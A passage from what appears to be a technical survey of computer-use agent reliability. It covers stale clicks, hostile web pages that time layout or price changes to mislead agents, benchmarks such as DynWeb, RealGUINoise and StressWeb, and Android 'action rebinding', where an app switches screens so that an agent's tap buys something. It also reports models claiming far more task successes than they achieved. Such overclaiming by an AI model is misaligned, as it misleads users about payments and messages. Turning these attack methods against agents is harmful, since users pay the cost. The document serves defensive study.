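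Waiting for the button to be ready suits a tester, who decided in advance that the click should happen. But an agent chose to click based on a particular view of the page, and if Playwright had to wait, the page has probably changed since then. For a payment or a deletion, a very short time limit would be safer, so that the click fails if the button isn't ready and the agent has to look again.

### Which agents get these checks

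An agent gets the checks if its clicks go through Playwright's locators. Playwright offers this through an MCP server, a program that makes its functions available to AI models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Playwright's *Snapshots* explains that the server sends the model the page's accessibility tree as text, with a short reference for each element:

`checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`

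To tick the box, the model issues a click on `e10`. Playwright finds the element with that reference and calculates where to click, so the model doesn't need to specify a position.

The same server has an optional mode for coordinate actions, which Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends for maps, charts, image editors and other content that the accessibility tree doesn't describe. The model receives a screenshot and returns coordinates to click, such as (850, 45). Playwright then has no element to check for visibility or stability, and no intended target to compare with the hit test result.

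Most of the agents in the first section always work this way, on desktops and without Playwright. Their harness could run similar checks, but it would first have to identify the intended element.

Even an agent that uses locators can bypass the checks. Playwright's "force" option turns off the less essential ones, including the check for covering elements. Before filling in a text field, Playwright checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not whether something covers it. Before pressing a key on an element, it doesn't check whether the element is visible, stable, uncovered or enabled. An agent that selects "Place order" and presses Enter may therefore place the order even if a pop-up covering the button says the price has changed.

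### References from an old snapshot

A reference such as `e10` is valid only until the page changes, unlike the stable file handle from the first section. Playwright's MCP server sends a new snapshot after most actions, which keeps the model's list of elements current as long as only the agent changes the page. If the page changes on its own, the model may use a reference to an element that no longer exists. The server then clicks nothing and returns an error with a suggestion to take a new snapshot, which requires another model call.

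Other tools try to recover when the page has changed. In agent-browser, a browser tool for AI agents, clicking an element that the page had replaced used to fail with a technical error. According to Vercel Labs' release notes, *github vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.20.6*, the tool now searches the current page for an element with the same role and name. This saves a model call when the page has only redrawn the same button, but if the page now contains two buttons with that name, the tool may choose the one the model didn't mean.

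An old reference is more dangerous when it still works but its element has become a different button. The developer leeguooooo (2026), who maintains an unofficial version of agent-browser, described an example from a page for writing a series of posts. The snapshot listed an "Add post" button and a "Post all" button. Before the click arrived, the page redrew itself using React, a common library for building web pages that often keeps an existing button and changes only its label. The "Add post" button became "Post all". The agent had only wanted to add a draft, but the reference still led to a real, visible button, and the click published the whole series.

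All five of Playwright's checks would pass on a button that is no longer what the model saw, because they only test whether an element is ready. Playwright's description of snapshots doesn't cover this case.

To fix this, the tool looks up the element's current role and name before each action and compares them with the snapshot. If they differ, it cancels the action and reports both labels, so the model can see what happened. The developer says the check adds 5 to 20 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call of several seconds. There are no measurements of how many wrong clicks it prevents.

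This comparison catches only changes that appear in the button's label. The tool stops the click if a button changes from "Pay $79" to "Pay $94". If the button is labeled "Place order" and the price changes elsewhere on the page, the names still match and the order goes through. A label with a countdown, such as "Reserve (4:59 left)", would cause a false alarm almost every time.

False alarms can also make a tool unusable. In a forum post titled *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its built-in browser rejected every click as out of date, even immediately after a new snapshot of an unchanging page with one button. Typing into fields with the same references worked, according to the post. Users then have a strong reason to turn the check off, and the unofficial version of agent-browser has a setting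 that turns off its own check.

### Why an agent can't simply try again

Testers can rerun a failed test because it uses made-up data in a copy of the application that they can reset. In an Android project called RESTMock, though, Romano and colleagues found that resetting the server between tests made the tests less reliable, because requests from the previous test were still running. An agent working in a real shop or mailbox usually can't reset anything.

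The Firefox repair was safe because tapping "Send to Device" again only opens another screen, and the button disappears once the tap has worked. Repeating a click is riskier when an agent clicks "Place order" and sees no change for three seconds. The screen can look the same whether the click was lost or the shop received it and is slow to respond. The agent should click again in the first case, but doing so in the second may order the ink twice.

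Retrying is therefore reasonable for actions that have the same result whether done once or twice, such as opening a page or selecting an option from a list. Before repeating a payment, a message or a deletion, the agent should look for evidence that the first attempt worked, for example in the list of recent orders. This check adds steps, and the list may take a while to update.

A test's author also writes down the correct result in advance, such as a basket total of $79, and the test fails if something else happens. The agent has only the user's request and its own reading of the screen. If it mistook one button for another before the click, it may carry the same mistake into its reading of the result. A later section covers systems that compare the screen before and after a click.

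Without a way to undo mistakes, even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If each action has a probability *p* of going wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Agent S2 needed 50 steps to create a user account. If each action has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 5%. To keep it below 1%, the agent could make no more than about one error in 5,000 actions.

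Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A slow website can spoil several clicks in a row, so the same average error rate would affect fewer tasks. Many errors would also be harmless, since an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. Errors matter most on the few clicks that pay, send or delete, and none of these studies of flaky tests measured the error rate for those clicks.

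## Web pages that change while the agent is deciding

When the Forbes homepage first appears, a visitor can click through to an article, but shortly afterwards the site loads an advertisement that covers part of the same area. A person would notice the advertisement, but an agent that took its screenshot before the advertisement loaded clicks where it saw the link and ends up on the advertiser's page.

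Jiang and colleagues open their study with this page, which involves no attack, but they are mainly concerned with a site owner who times such changes on purpose. They assume that the owner controls everything on the site's own pages, can't tamper with the browser, the agent or the model, and must keep the site working normally for human visitors. Under these limits, an attack is an ordinary page update timed to happen while the agent is deciding.

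### Three kinds of change

The researchers built a benchmark called DynWeb to test agents under repeatable conditions. It has nine web pages, each with a short task and a change that follows a fixed schedule. The changes fall into three groups.

| Kind of change | Example task | What happens after the agent has looked | The agent fails if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Enter the article site and summarize the article | A subscription pop-up appears where the "Enter" button was | Ends up on the subscription page |
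| Data | Buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less | The price rises from $500 to $700 | Buys the ticket anyway |
| Expiring state | Log in with a one-time code | The code expires | Submits the expired code |

The other six pages work the same way. On one, a carousel moves on to another advertisement, and on another, an advertisement appears late and pushes a product down the page. On three more, a stock price that was rising starts to fall, an item sells out, and an auction bid passes the user's limit. In the second expiry task, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) times out.

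Each page has a fixed rule that determines from the page's final state whether the agent failed. The rule covers only whether the change misled the agent, not what a dishonest site might do next.

The researchers added five tasks on real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. People watched these runs and stopped any that looked likely to do harm.

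Some of the failures are much more serious than others. Buying a $700 ticket costs the user money, while an expired code usually just means another attempt. On Yahoo Finance, the agent only has to report Apple's share price, and it fails if the price on the page has changed by the time it answers. The price changes every few seconds during market hours, and one reasoning step typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, so the agent will nearly always fail.

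### Ten agents, two ways of clicking

Jiang and colleagues ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 tasks. The table shows how many tasks of each kind each agent failed.

| Agents | How they click | Layout (5 tasks) | Data (7 tasks) | Expiring state (2 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | On elements | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Midscene | At coordinates | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| computer-use-demo, openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S | At coordinates | 5 | 7 | 2 |

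Seven agents failed every task. Six of them work from screenshots, and the seventh, Midscene, also reads the page's structure (the DOM). Reading the DOM didn't protect Midscene. It can identify the right button as an element while it plans, but it then sends its click to a screen position with no reference to the element, and another element may occupy that position by then.

The three agents that click on elements kept that reference. If the element had moved, the click followed it, and if it had disappeared, the action usually failed without hitting anything else. The pop-up task is harder to explain because an ordinary mouse click on the right element can still hit a pop-up that covers it. The agents' software probably either checked for covering elements or triggered the button directly.

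All three agents resisted every layout change, and the other seven resisted none. The set of layout changes is narrow, though. Three of the five tasks use carousels, and none has a button that keeps its place in the DOM but gets a new label. That kind of change occurred in the earlier example, where the "Add post" button became "Post all" and an element action published the whole series.

Element actions can't help when the data on a page changes. The "Buy" button on the ticket page is the same element at $500 and at $700, so the agent clicks the button it meant to click even if the price has changed.

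### Watching the page during planning

The defence that Jiang and colleagues propose monitors the page from the agent's last look until its click:

1. When the agent observes the page, attach two monitors. One records changes to the DOM, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. Keep collecting records while the model plans.
3. Just before the action, read the records.
4. If there are none, carry out the action. If there are any, cancel it and alert the user.

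With *M* for the set of DOM records and *R* for the set of size records, the action goes ahead only if

*M* ∪ *R* = ∅.

The DOM monitor records added and removed elements, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does or means, such as its identifier, its link address or whether it is disabled. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. It treats changes the same wherever they occur on the page, so an advertisement that refreshes at the bottom cancels a click on a button at the top.

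The researchers added the defence to openai-cua-sample-app, a sample agent from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 tasks ten times. A task counted as failed if the change misled the agent in any run. The agent failed all 14 tasks without the defence and none with it. The researchers also tried adding a warning to the prompt to be careful about page updates, but it made no difference. A warning can't help when the page changes after the model has already chosen its action.

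The monitoring added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

### The last 0.13 seconds

The final check and the click are still separate commands, and the page can change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. They then worked out how easily a hostile page could make a change inside it. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b* seconds, and the gap lasts *w* seconds. The page has to guess when planning will end. If *w* is shorter than *b* − *a*, its best chance of success is

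*w* / (*b* − *a*).

Their agent took about 10 to 15 seconds to plan, which gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%.

In the actual test, 2 of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and 3 of 1,000 succeeded when it changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. The formula predicts about 26 in each case. Real planning times have no fixed limits, as the researchers point out, and a wider spread would lower the success rate. But planning times would have to spread over about 50 seconds to explain the whole difference. The part of the gap in which a change can do harm may also be shorter than 0.13 seconds.

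A rate of 0.2% is low for one user, but a site that 100,000 agents visited would succeed about 200 times. The test also assumes that the page can only guess when to change. Pages can detect a pointer moving over a button, which might be a better signal than a timer. Neither of the two strategies used it.

### What the two monitors miss

Both monitors are standard browser functions, so their definitions show which changes they report. The *DOM Standard* from WHATWG, the group that maintains the core standards for web pages, defines the first one, MutationObserver. It can report when an element gains or loses a child, a piece of text changes, or an attribute changes. A developer can limit which attributes it reports by listing their exact names.

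W3C's *Resize Observer Module Level 1* defines the second, ResizeObserver, which compares an element's size with the last size it reported and normally ignores the element's position. According to SitePen's *exploring the resize observer proposal*, it also ignores CSS transforms, which move, rotate or scale an element after the browser has laid out the page.

Under these definitions, a pop-up over the "Place order" button leaves the button's size unchanged, so the size monitor does not report it. This contradicts the claim by Jiang and colleagues that an overlay changes the boxes of the elements beneath it and that the size monitor reports this change. The defence still catches most pop-ups, because a page normally inserts them into the DOM or changes an attribute to show them.

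| Change on the checkout page | Does the defence record it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The page inserts a banner or a pop-up | Yes | The DOM has a new element |
| The total rises from $79 to $94 | Yes | The text changes |
| The shop disables "Place order" | Yes | The `disabled` attribute changes |
| A chat window already on the screen slides over the button in a timed animation | No | Neither the DOM nor any size changes |
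| A script changes the quantity field from 1 to 10 | No | The field's current value is neither text nor an attribute in the DOM |
| An advertisement in a frame from another website changes its content | No | The monitors can enter only frames from the same site |
| The shop raises the price on its server but doesn't update the page | No | Nothing on the page changes |

A hit test just before the click, like Playwright's fourth check, would catch the chat window. The agent would have to compare the quantity field's value separately.

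The size monitor always sends a report when it starts watching an element, because it has no earlier size for comparison. The published algorithm, taken literally, would count these first reports as changes and cancel every action. A working version has to discard them, as the researchers presumably did.

The other problem is timing. A program can read the DOM monitor's pending records at any moment, but the size monitor reports changes only when the browser next updates the display. The check may therefore miss a size change that happens just before the click.

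### How often the defence would stop a good click

Jiang and colleagues report how often a page change misled the agent, but not how often the agent finished its task with the defence on. An agent that never clicked anything would also have been misled 0% of the time. In the one-time code task, cancelling the action prevents a failed login, but the user still isn't logged in.

A simple model gives an idea of the cost. If recorded changes arrive at random, *m* seconds apart on average, and planning takes *t* seconds, the share of actions that the defence cancels is

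1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

With a change every 5 seconds and 10 seconds of planning, that is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

| Average time between changes | Cancelled with 10 s of planning | Cancelled with 1 s of planning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 86% | 18% |
| 30 seconds | 28% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 3% | 0.3% |

The published version alerts the user after each cancellation. An agent could instead look again and make a new plan, but on the busiest page in the table it would need an average of 7.4 attempts (e²) for each click. At 10 seconds an attempt, that is 74 seconds. If a price updated exactly every 5 seconds, an agent that needed 10 seconds to plan would never click. Two of the study's own test sites, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, update their prices every few seconds.

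The researchers acknowledge that harmless updates will cause pauses, and suggest that site owners keep their layouts stable and separate advertisements from the main controls. An agent's developer could also monitor less of the page. If only one change in 20 affected something the agent relied on, relevant changes would come 100 seconds apart and the defence would cancel about 10% of actions. The software would then need a list of what the agent relied on. The target button is easy to include, but on the checkout page the list should also contain the total, which is a separate element.

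### Freezing the page or attaching a condition

Browsers could close the remaining gap themselves. Jiang and colleagues propose two new functions. The first would briefly freeze part of a page, such as the area around the target button. During the freeze, the page couldn't change that part of the DOM, move its contents or put an overlay on it. The rest of the page would keep working.

The second would let an agent attach a condition to an action, such as "click this element if it still has the same attributes and position". The browser would test the condition and click in one step. If the condition no longer held, the browser would return an error and the agent would look again. This is the web equivalent of the Unix remedy in the first section, where the operating system tests the permission and opens the file in one operation.

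A freeze covers only the moment of the click, so the agent would still have to check what changed during planning. Neither function can control the shop's server, and only the server can guarantee a price at the moment of sale. If the price rises there while the page is frozen, the agent still sees $79, but the shop may charge $94.

A condition also has to refer to the live page. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, gives each observation of a web page a revision number and attaches that number to the agent's next action. If the system has recorded a newer observation since then, it rejects the action, as it did in both trials with an outdated number. But in both trials where the page changed and the system had not recorded a new observation, the number was still current, so the system allowed the action.

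Chrome has something closer to a conditional click. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's browser, includes a framework through which an AI agent can operate web pages. For a coordinate action, it works as follows:

1. The browser keeps the page content from the agent's last observation and finds the element that was at the chosen point.
2. Just before the click, it performs a hit test at the same point on the live page.
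3. If the hit test finds an element that is neither the observed one nor inside it, the browser registers a mismatch.

This gives a coordinate click an intended target, which Playwright's coordinate mode lacks. On the checkout page, after the 60-pixel banner appears, the hit test returns "Add express delivery" where the agent had seen "Place order". For an element action, Chromium tests whether something covers the element's click point. It also records whether that point has moved outside the element's earlier box, but it doesn't stop the click if it has, so the action would still reach "Place order" in its new position.

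The browser refuses to click a changed or covered target only if a particular feature setting is on. With the setting off, it logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. It also clicks if it has no earlier element to compare with the target. The check doesn't read text, so the click would still go through if the total had changed to $94.

Browser developers have also worked on clickjacking, in which a site tricks a person into clicking something hidden or disguised. The W3C draft standard *User Interface Security and the Visibility API* was meant to prevent this by calculating whether an element is visible. A later function with a similar purpose, Intersection Observer v2, can confirm that nothing covers or visually alters an element, according to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*. It is deliberately strict and treats even a button with 99% opacity as not visible. Web Platform DX's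 *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

An agent could use this function to detect covered targets, but the function's designers had human visitors in mind. In the example from web.dev, an advertisement accepts a click only if it has been fully visible for at least 800 milliseconds, which gives a person a chance to see it. An agent that plans for 10 seconds may have taken its screenshot long before the advertisement appeared.

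### Preparing the decision in advance

Another approach is to do the slow reasoning before the page changes, as Dong and colleagues do in a system called Adaptive Anticipatory Policy Trees. While the screen isn't changing, the model writes a short list of possible events, each with a description of what to look for, an action and a deadline. When the screen changes, a much shorter call to the same model only picks the matching entry, and the system carries out the prepared action. If nothing matches or the deadline has passed, the system takes no action and plans again.

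The researchers gave the prepared agent the key-press test from the first section, with three possible keys and a prompt that vanished after 650 milliseconds. It pressed the right key in time in 33 of 42 trials (79%), while the same model working in the usual way did so in 21 (50%). Choosing a prepared action took roughly 0.3 seconds. The agent needed about 2.4 seconds of quiet to prepare, and it generated 3.2 times as much text as the model working in the usual way, most of it during the quiet period.

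Neither agent pressed a wrong key in these trials. Suppressing late and unmatched decisions helps prevent wrong presses, but they did occur when the researchers allowed too few entries for the number of possible events. The method also depends heavily on the model. Only two of the six models could write valid lists and choose the right entry quickly enough to benefit.

On the checkout page, an agent could prepare the rule "if the total is $80 or less, click 'Place order'; otherwise stop". It would then check the total on a fresh view of the page about 0.3 seconds before clicking. If changes come every 5 seconds on average, the chance of one during that gap is about 6%, compared with 86% during 10 seconds of planning. Dong and colleagues tested disappearing prompts, not changing prices, so this is only an estimate of how much the shorter gap would help.

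The prepared agent did no better on an outside set of 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where it completed 6 and the ordinary agent completed 7. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed were all dashboard tasks with a deadline, where the model could list the right responses beforehand. The five that only the ordinary agent completed needed several steps in a row, or depended on a value or position that appeared only later.

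Other systems prepare a whole program in advance, which Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) propose in *ActionEngine* to avoid the delay and expense of calling a model for every action. Such a program could read the total and click "Place order" a few milliseconds later, but only if its author had included that check. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that fixes the order of its steps and the website functions it may use before it interacts with the live site. This suits tasks whose steps are known beforehand. Even then, Baya's developers found that web agents often have to repair a failing plan partway through, and that doing so securely is difficult.

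## Everyday pop-ups, delays and calls: the RealGUINoise benchmark

Cookie banners, slow servers and incoming phone calls can mislead an agent without anyone intending harm or timing them to coincide with the agent's planning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents against this kind of non-adversarial interference in *RealGUINoise*, fixing every disturbance in advance and tuning none to a particular agent.

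The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones. The web tasks run on saved copies of real sites such as the BBC, Amazon and YouTube, and the phone tasks run in five open-source apps. Each task has a clean version and a disturbed version with the same instruction and goal. The researchers count 42 kinds of interference (their appendix lists 46) and sort them into four groups: visual, temporal, behavioral and logical.

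The RealGUINoise evaluation covered seven agent frameworks, each with its own harness. Five worked on the web tasks and two on the phone tasks. Six used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use used Claude Opus 4.8 because it depends on Anthropic's own tools. Each framework attempted every task for its platform three times without disturbances and three times with them, with at most ten steps per attempt. In a pilot study, people completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same limit.

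### Completion, safety and detours

Under the Pass@3 measure, a task counts as completed if at least one of the three runs succeeds. The researchers report the relative loss, so a fall from 40% of tasks completed to 20% is a loss of 50%.

The safety score is the share of runs in which the agent took none of the unsafe actions and caused none of the consequences that the researchers had listed for that task.

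The third measure, the Action Difference Rate (ADR), compares the steps of a disturbed run with those of a clean one:

ADR = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of steps the agent replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of steps in the clean run. Suppose an agent normally places an order in four steps. If it needs one more step to close a cookie banner, the ADR is 1/4, or 0.25. If it gives up before the first step, all four are missing and the ADR is 1. A high value can therefore come from an agent that works its way around an obstacle, and a low one from an agent that stops early.

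### How much the interference cost

Every agent completed fewer tasks under interference, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. Self-Operating Computer completed the most tasks both without interference (85.6%) and with it (71.4%). WebVoyager's completion rate fell from 31.3% to 17.9%.

| Group | Examples | Relative loss in completion | Mean ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
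| Temporal | Slow loading, a sudden redirect, an incoming call | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | Misleading labels, text in a regional dialect | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioral | A CAPTCHA, a menu that opens only when the pointer is over it | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | Tiny text, a cookie banner, an invisible frame over the page | 16.0% | 1.15 |

Pop-ups may still be harmful despite the low figure for visual interference, because that group combines changes of font and color with objects that cover the page. Blurring the page or removing its color barely reduced task completions, while embedding another page in a window eliminated them all. Each kind of interference has only four or five tasks on average, so the figures for single kinds are rough.

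The scores also cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many failures came from clicking the wrong element and how many came from misreading the page or running out of steps.

Safety also fell for every agent. Among the web agents, Claude Computer Use fell the most, from 98.6% to 78.6%, so about one in five of its disturbed runs included something unsafe. On the phone tasks, Mobile-Agent-E fell from 100% to 80.0% and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%.

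In one shopping task, the agent had to search for a white dress, but it clicked a deceptive banner and landed on a page that stood in for a hijacked site. It then looked for the dress in the page's source code, returned to the shop, and reached the ten-step limit soon after submitting the search. The benchmark counts arriving at the hijacked page as unsafe and scores it the same as a more serious mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their logical interference overlaps with dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend.

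### Fourteen phone tasks

The largest losses come from a very small sample. Both phone agents completed 14 of the 35 clean tasks (40.0%). Under interference, Mobile-Agent-E completed 9 and AppAgent completed 3. One more completed task under interference would have reduced AppAgent's loss from 78.6% to 71.4%.

AppAgent's fall from 14 completed tasks to 3 is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. If the 35 tasks were a random sample of phone tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for completion rates under interference would be about 2% to 23% for AppAgent and about 13% to 43% for Mobile-Agent-E. The benchmark therefore provides only weak evidence about how much more robust Mobile-Agent-E is than AppAgent.

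### Why coordinate agents did better here than in DynWeb

In DynWeb, the agents that clicked on elements resisted every layout change, while those that clicked at coordinates resisted none. The results for visual interference in RealGUINoise seem to show the opposite tendency.

| Agent | How it picks a target | Relative loss under visual interference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Through tool calls | 6.2% |
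| Claude Computer Use | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Elements | 62.5% |

Both studies tested WebVoyager and Browser-Use. The studies differ mainly in when the change happens. In DynWeb, the page changes after the agent has looked at it, which is when a reference to an element helps. Most of the visual interference in RealGUINoise, such as tiny text or odd colors, is already there when the agent takes its screenshot. An agent that uses coordinates can then aim at what it sees, while one that uses elements has to identify the right element first. Wu and colleagues suggest that this step may be affected more when the page looks unusual.

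The two studies also define failure differently. If an element agent finds that its button is gone and does nothing, DynWeb counts that as resisting the change. In RealGUINoise, the task remains incomplete unless the agent finishes it another way.

The agents also differ in many other ways. Model choice can't explain the whole pattern, because Self-Operating Computer, WebVoyager and Browser-Use all ran on GPT-5.5. But these three also receive different views of the page and organize their steps differently, and OpenManus, which belongs to neither group, lost the least. Wu and colleagues therefore call the association exploratory and draw no conclusion about its cause. The phone figures add little evidence because neither phone agent completed more than 14 clean tasks, so losses of 12.5% and 62.5% must mean one task out of eight and five out of eight.

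A fairer test would keep the same model and change only the source of the coordinates. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this on 152 Android tasks interrupted by low-battery warnings, permission requests and similar dialogs. In one version, the model chose the action and the software took the coordinates from the app's list of elements. In the other, the model worked out the coordinates from the screenshot.

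| Model and source of position | Completed without interruptions | Completed with interruptions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, element list | 80.3% | 68.4% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot | 45.3% | 41.3% | 9% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, element list | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, screenshot | 56.6% | 19.7% | 65% |

With Gemini, the screenshot version had the smaller relative loss but completed far fewer tasks in both conditions, so ranking by relative loss would put the worse agent first. These models are older, and newer ones are probably better at finding positions in a screenshot, but the measure can still rank a worse agent higher.

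### One success in three runs

Pass@3 gives full credit to an agent that fails twice and succeeds once. But someone who asks an agent to order printer ink gets one run, and if that run fails, the agent may already have ordered the wrong cartridge.

It also hides part of the damage from interference. If an agent succeeds independently with probability *p* in each run, its chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and its chance of three successes is *p*³.

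| Success in a single run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

If interference cut an agent's success rate from 90% to 60%, the agent would lose a third of its successful runs, but its Pass@3 would fall by only about 6%. Pass@3 understates the loss most for good agents, so it exaggerates the gap between their losses and those of bad agents. If all tasks were equally difficult, Self-Operating Computer's 16.6% drop in Pass@3 would mean losing about 28% of its successful runs, and WebVoyager's 42.9% drop would mean losing about 46%.

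Real tasks vary in difficulty, so only repeated runs can show how reliable an agent is. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. It therefore both succeeded and failed on about 42% of the tasks, even though the researchers had not deliberately disturbed anything.

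In a separate test with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and completed 61.2% of tasks all three times. The share of tasks it completed all three times fell to 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes to the screen. GPT-5's share fell less, from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and the Kimi model's hardly changed.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to spell out what the scoring required, GPT-5's share of tasks completed all three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words helped two smaller models but made a third worse.

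Run-to-run variation also makes the ADR hard to interpret. RealGUINoise reports an average ADR of 0.81 even when the clean and disturbed runs both succeeded. Two clean runs of the same agent would probably differ too, and without a measure of that difference, it's unclear how much of the 0.81 is due to interference.

### GPT-5.5 as the judge

GPT-5.5 also did the scoring. It received the recorded screenshots and actions, the success criteria, and the list of unsafe actions, and was instructed to ignore the agent's own claims of success.

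To test the judge, members of the research team labeled a sample of runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 94.4% of completion labels and 97.2% of safety labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for completion and 0.84 for safety.

These figures are consistent with a sample of 36 runs, of which only three or four were unsafe. If that was the sample, it had too few unsafe runs to give a reliable estimate of how often the judge misses an unsafe action. The judge's model, GPT-5.5, also drove six of the seven agents, so separate agreement figures for Claude Computer Use would help show whether the judge favored agents running on the same model.

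Under the instructions, a run passed if the agent performed the correct action at any point, even if it became confused afterwards. For example, an agent that placed the right order and then went back to change it could still pass.

### A click that only selects

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts instead of a model judge to check the state of the page after each action. It ran eight models through the same Playwright-based software, so differences between frameworks could not affect the comparison. The benchmark has 149 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, and the score is the share of intermediate goals the agent reaches.

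| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54% |
| Extra and hidden elements in the DOM | 50% |
| Actions that fail at random 35% of the time | 46% |
| Moved, rotated and resized elements | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | 26% |

People reached every goal in all seven conditions. The double-click result matters most for understanding what a click does. The agent clicks the right button, but this only selects it. A locator, a readiness check or a fresh screenshot before the click would not help, because nothing is wrong with the target. The agent has to notice after the click that the page hasn't advanced.

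The models were poor at noticing their own failures. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence that a payment or message went through.

### Getting past an interruption

Some interruptions are easy to handle because the agent can dismiss them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, most dialogs had a simple way to do this, such as a "Close" button next to "Install Now". With both buttons available, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% of the tasks it could do without interruptions. When "Install Now" was the only choice and the agent had to navigate back afterwards, it completed 41%. For AgentCPM-GUI, the rate fell from 82% to 9%.

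Sometimes the right response is to wait or to ask for help. For *GUI-Robust*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected seven common problems from recordings of people using websites and Windows programs, including login pages, CAPTCHAs and lost connections. Their dataset lets an agent answer "wait" or "human" as well as click. The dataset consists of fixed screenshots, so it can test whether an agent recognizes a problem but not whether it recovers from a wrong response.

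Recovery can fail even when the agent sees the current screen. In one D-GARA test, an app crashed after GPT-4o typed a search term. The model reopened the app and returned to the search page, where the box now contained a suggested term. It pressed the search button without retyping its own term, apparently because its record of earlier steps showed that it had already typed it. Comparing screenshots just before the click would not have caught this mistake, because the outdated information was in the agent's history.

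## Phone apps that switch while the agent is deciding: action rebinding on Android

An incoming call can delay a phone agent or, worse, make it tap the wrong button. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent sending a message. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap the send button, but the phone rings before the tap arrives. The call screen puts a different button in the same spot, so the tap answers the call.

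The tap is a stale action, an instance of the TOCTOU flaw from the first section, but it lands in a different app. *Zero-Permission Manipulation* shows that an app can also cause this mismatch on purpose, which the paper calls action rebinding. The paper first appeared in January 2026 and was later accepted at the security conference CCS.

Accidents of this kind should be rare. A task with 20 taps and a 10-second gap before each one gives a call 200 seconds in which to interrupt. If the phone gets a call every three hours on average, the chance of one arriving in that time is just under 2%, and the tap must also land on the answer button. This estimate doesn't apply when an app causes the switch itself.

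### When one app opens another

Suppose a user asks the agent to write a note in a notes app made by a dishonest developer. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap "New note". While the model is still working, the notes app opens a shopping app that is already on the phone. If the shopping app has a purchase button at the same spot, the agent taps it and buys something.

Action rebinding relies on Android's normal behavior, not a flaw in its code. Android delivers a tap to whichever app is at that point on the screen, and the agents don't check which app it is. An app on the screen can open another one without a special permission, which is how a link in a message opens a map. Android also keeps an app's state in the background, including half-filled forms and open dialogs, so a later tap can continue where an earlier one stopped.

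Android normally protects apps by isolating them from one another. The notes app can't read the shopping app's data or press its buttons, and it can't send a text message unless the user has allowed it to. But a phone agent has to work across apps, so it has access to all of them. Android treats the agent's tap on the shopping app as a legitimate tap on the user's behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The Unix program in the first section, which opened a file with administrator rights for an ordinary user, had the same problem.

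The attack works only if the user has installed the dishonest app and asked the agent to use it. The app's developer must also know where the target button appears on that kind of phone and roughly how long the agent takes to decide. Qian and colleagues assume that the developer can learn both from a similar phone.

### Six agents and 15 tasks

The researchers tested six open-source agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, MobiAgent and AutoGLM. They ran most of the tests on one phone with Android 15. The 15 tasks included switching an alarm on or off, taking a photo, sending a text message, deleting files and making a purchase. Eight tasks needed one redirected tap and seven needed several. Each combination of agent and task counts once in the table.

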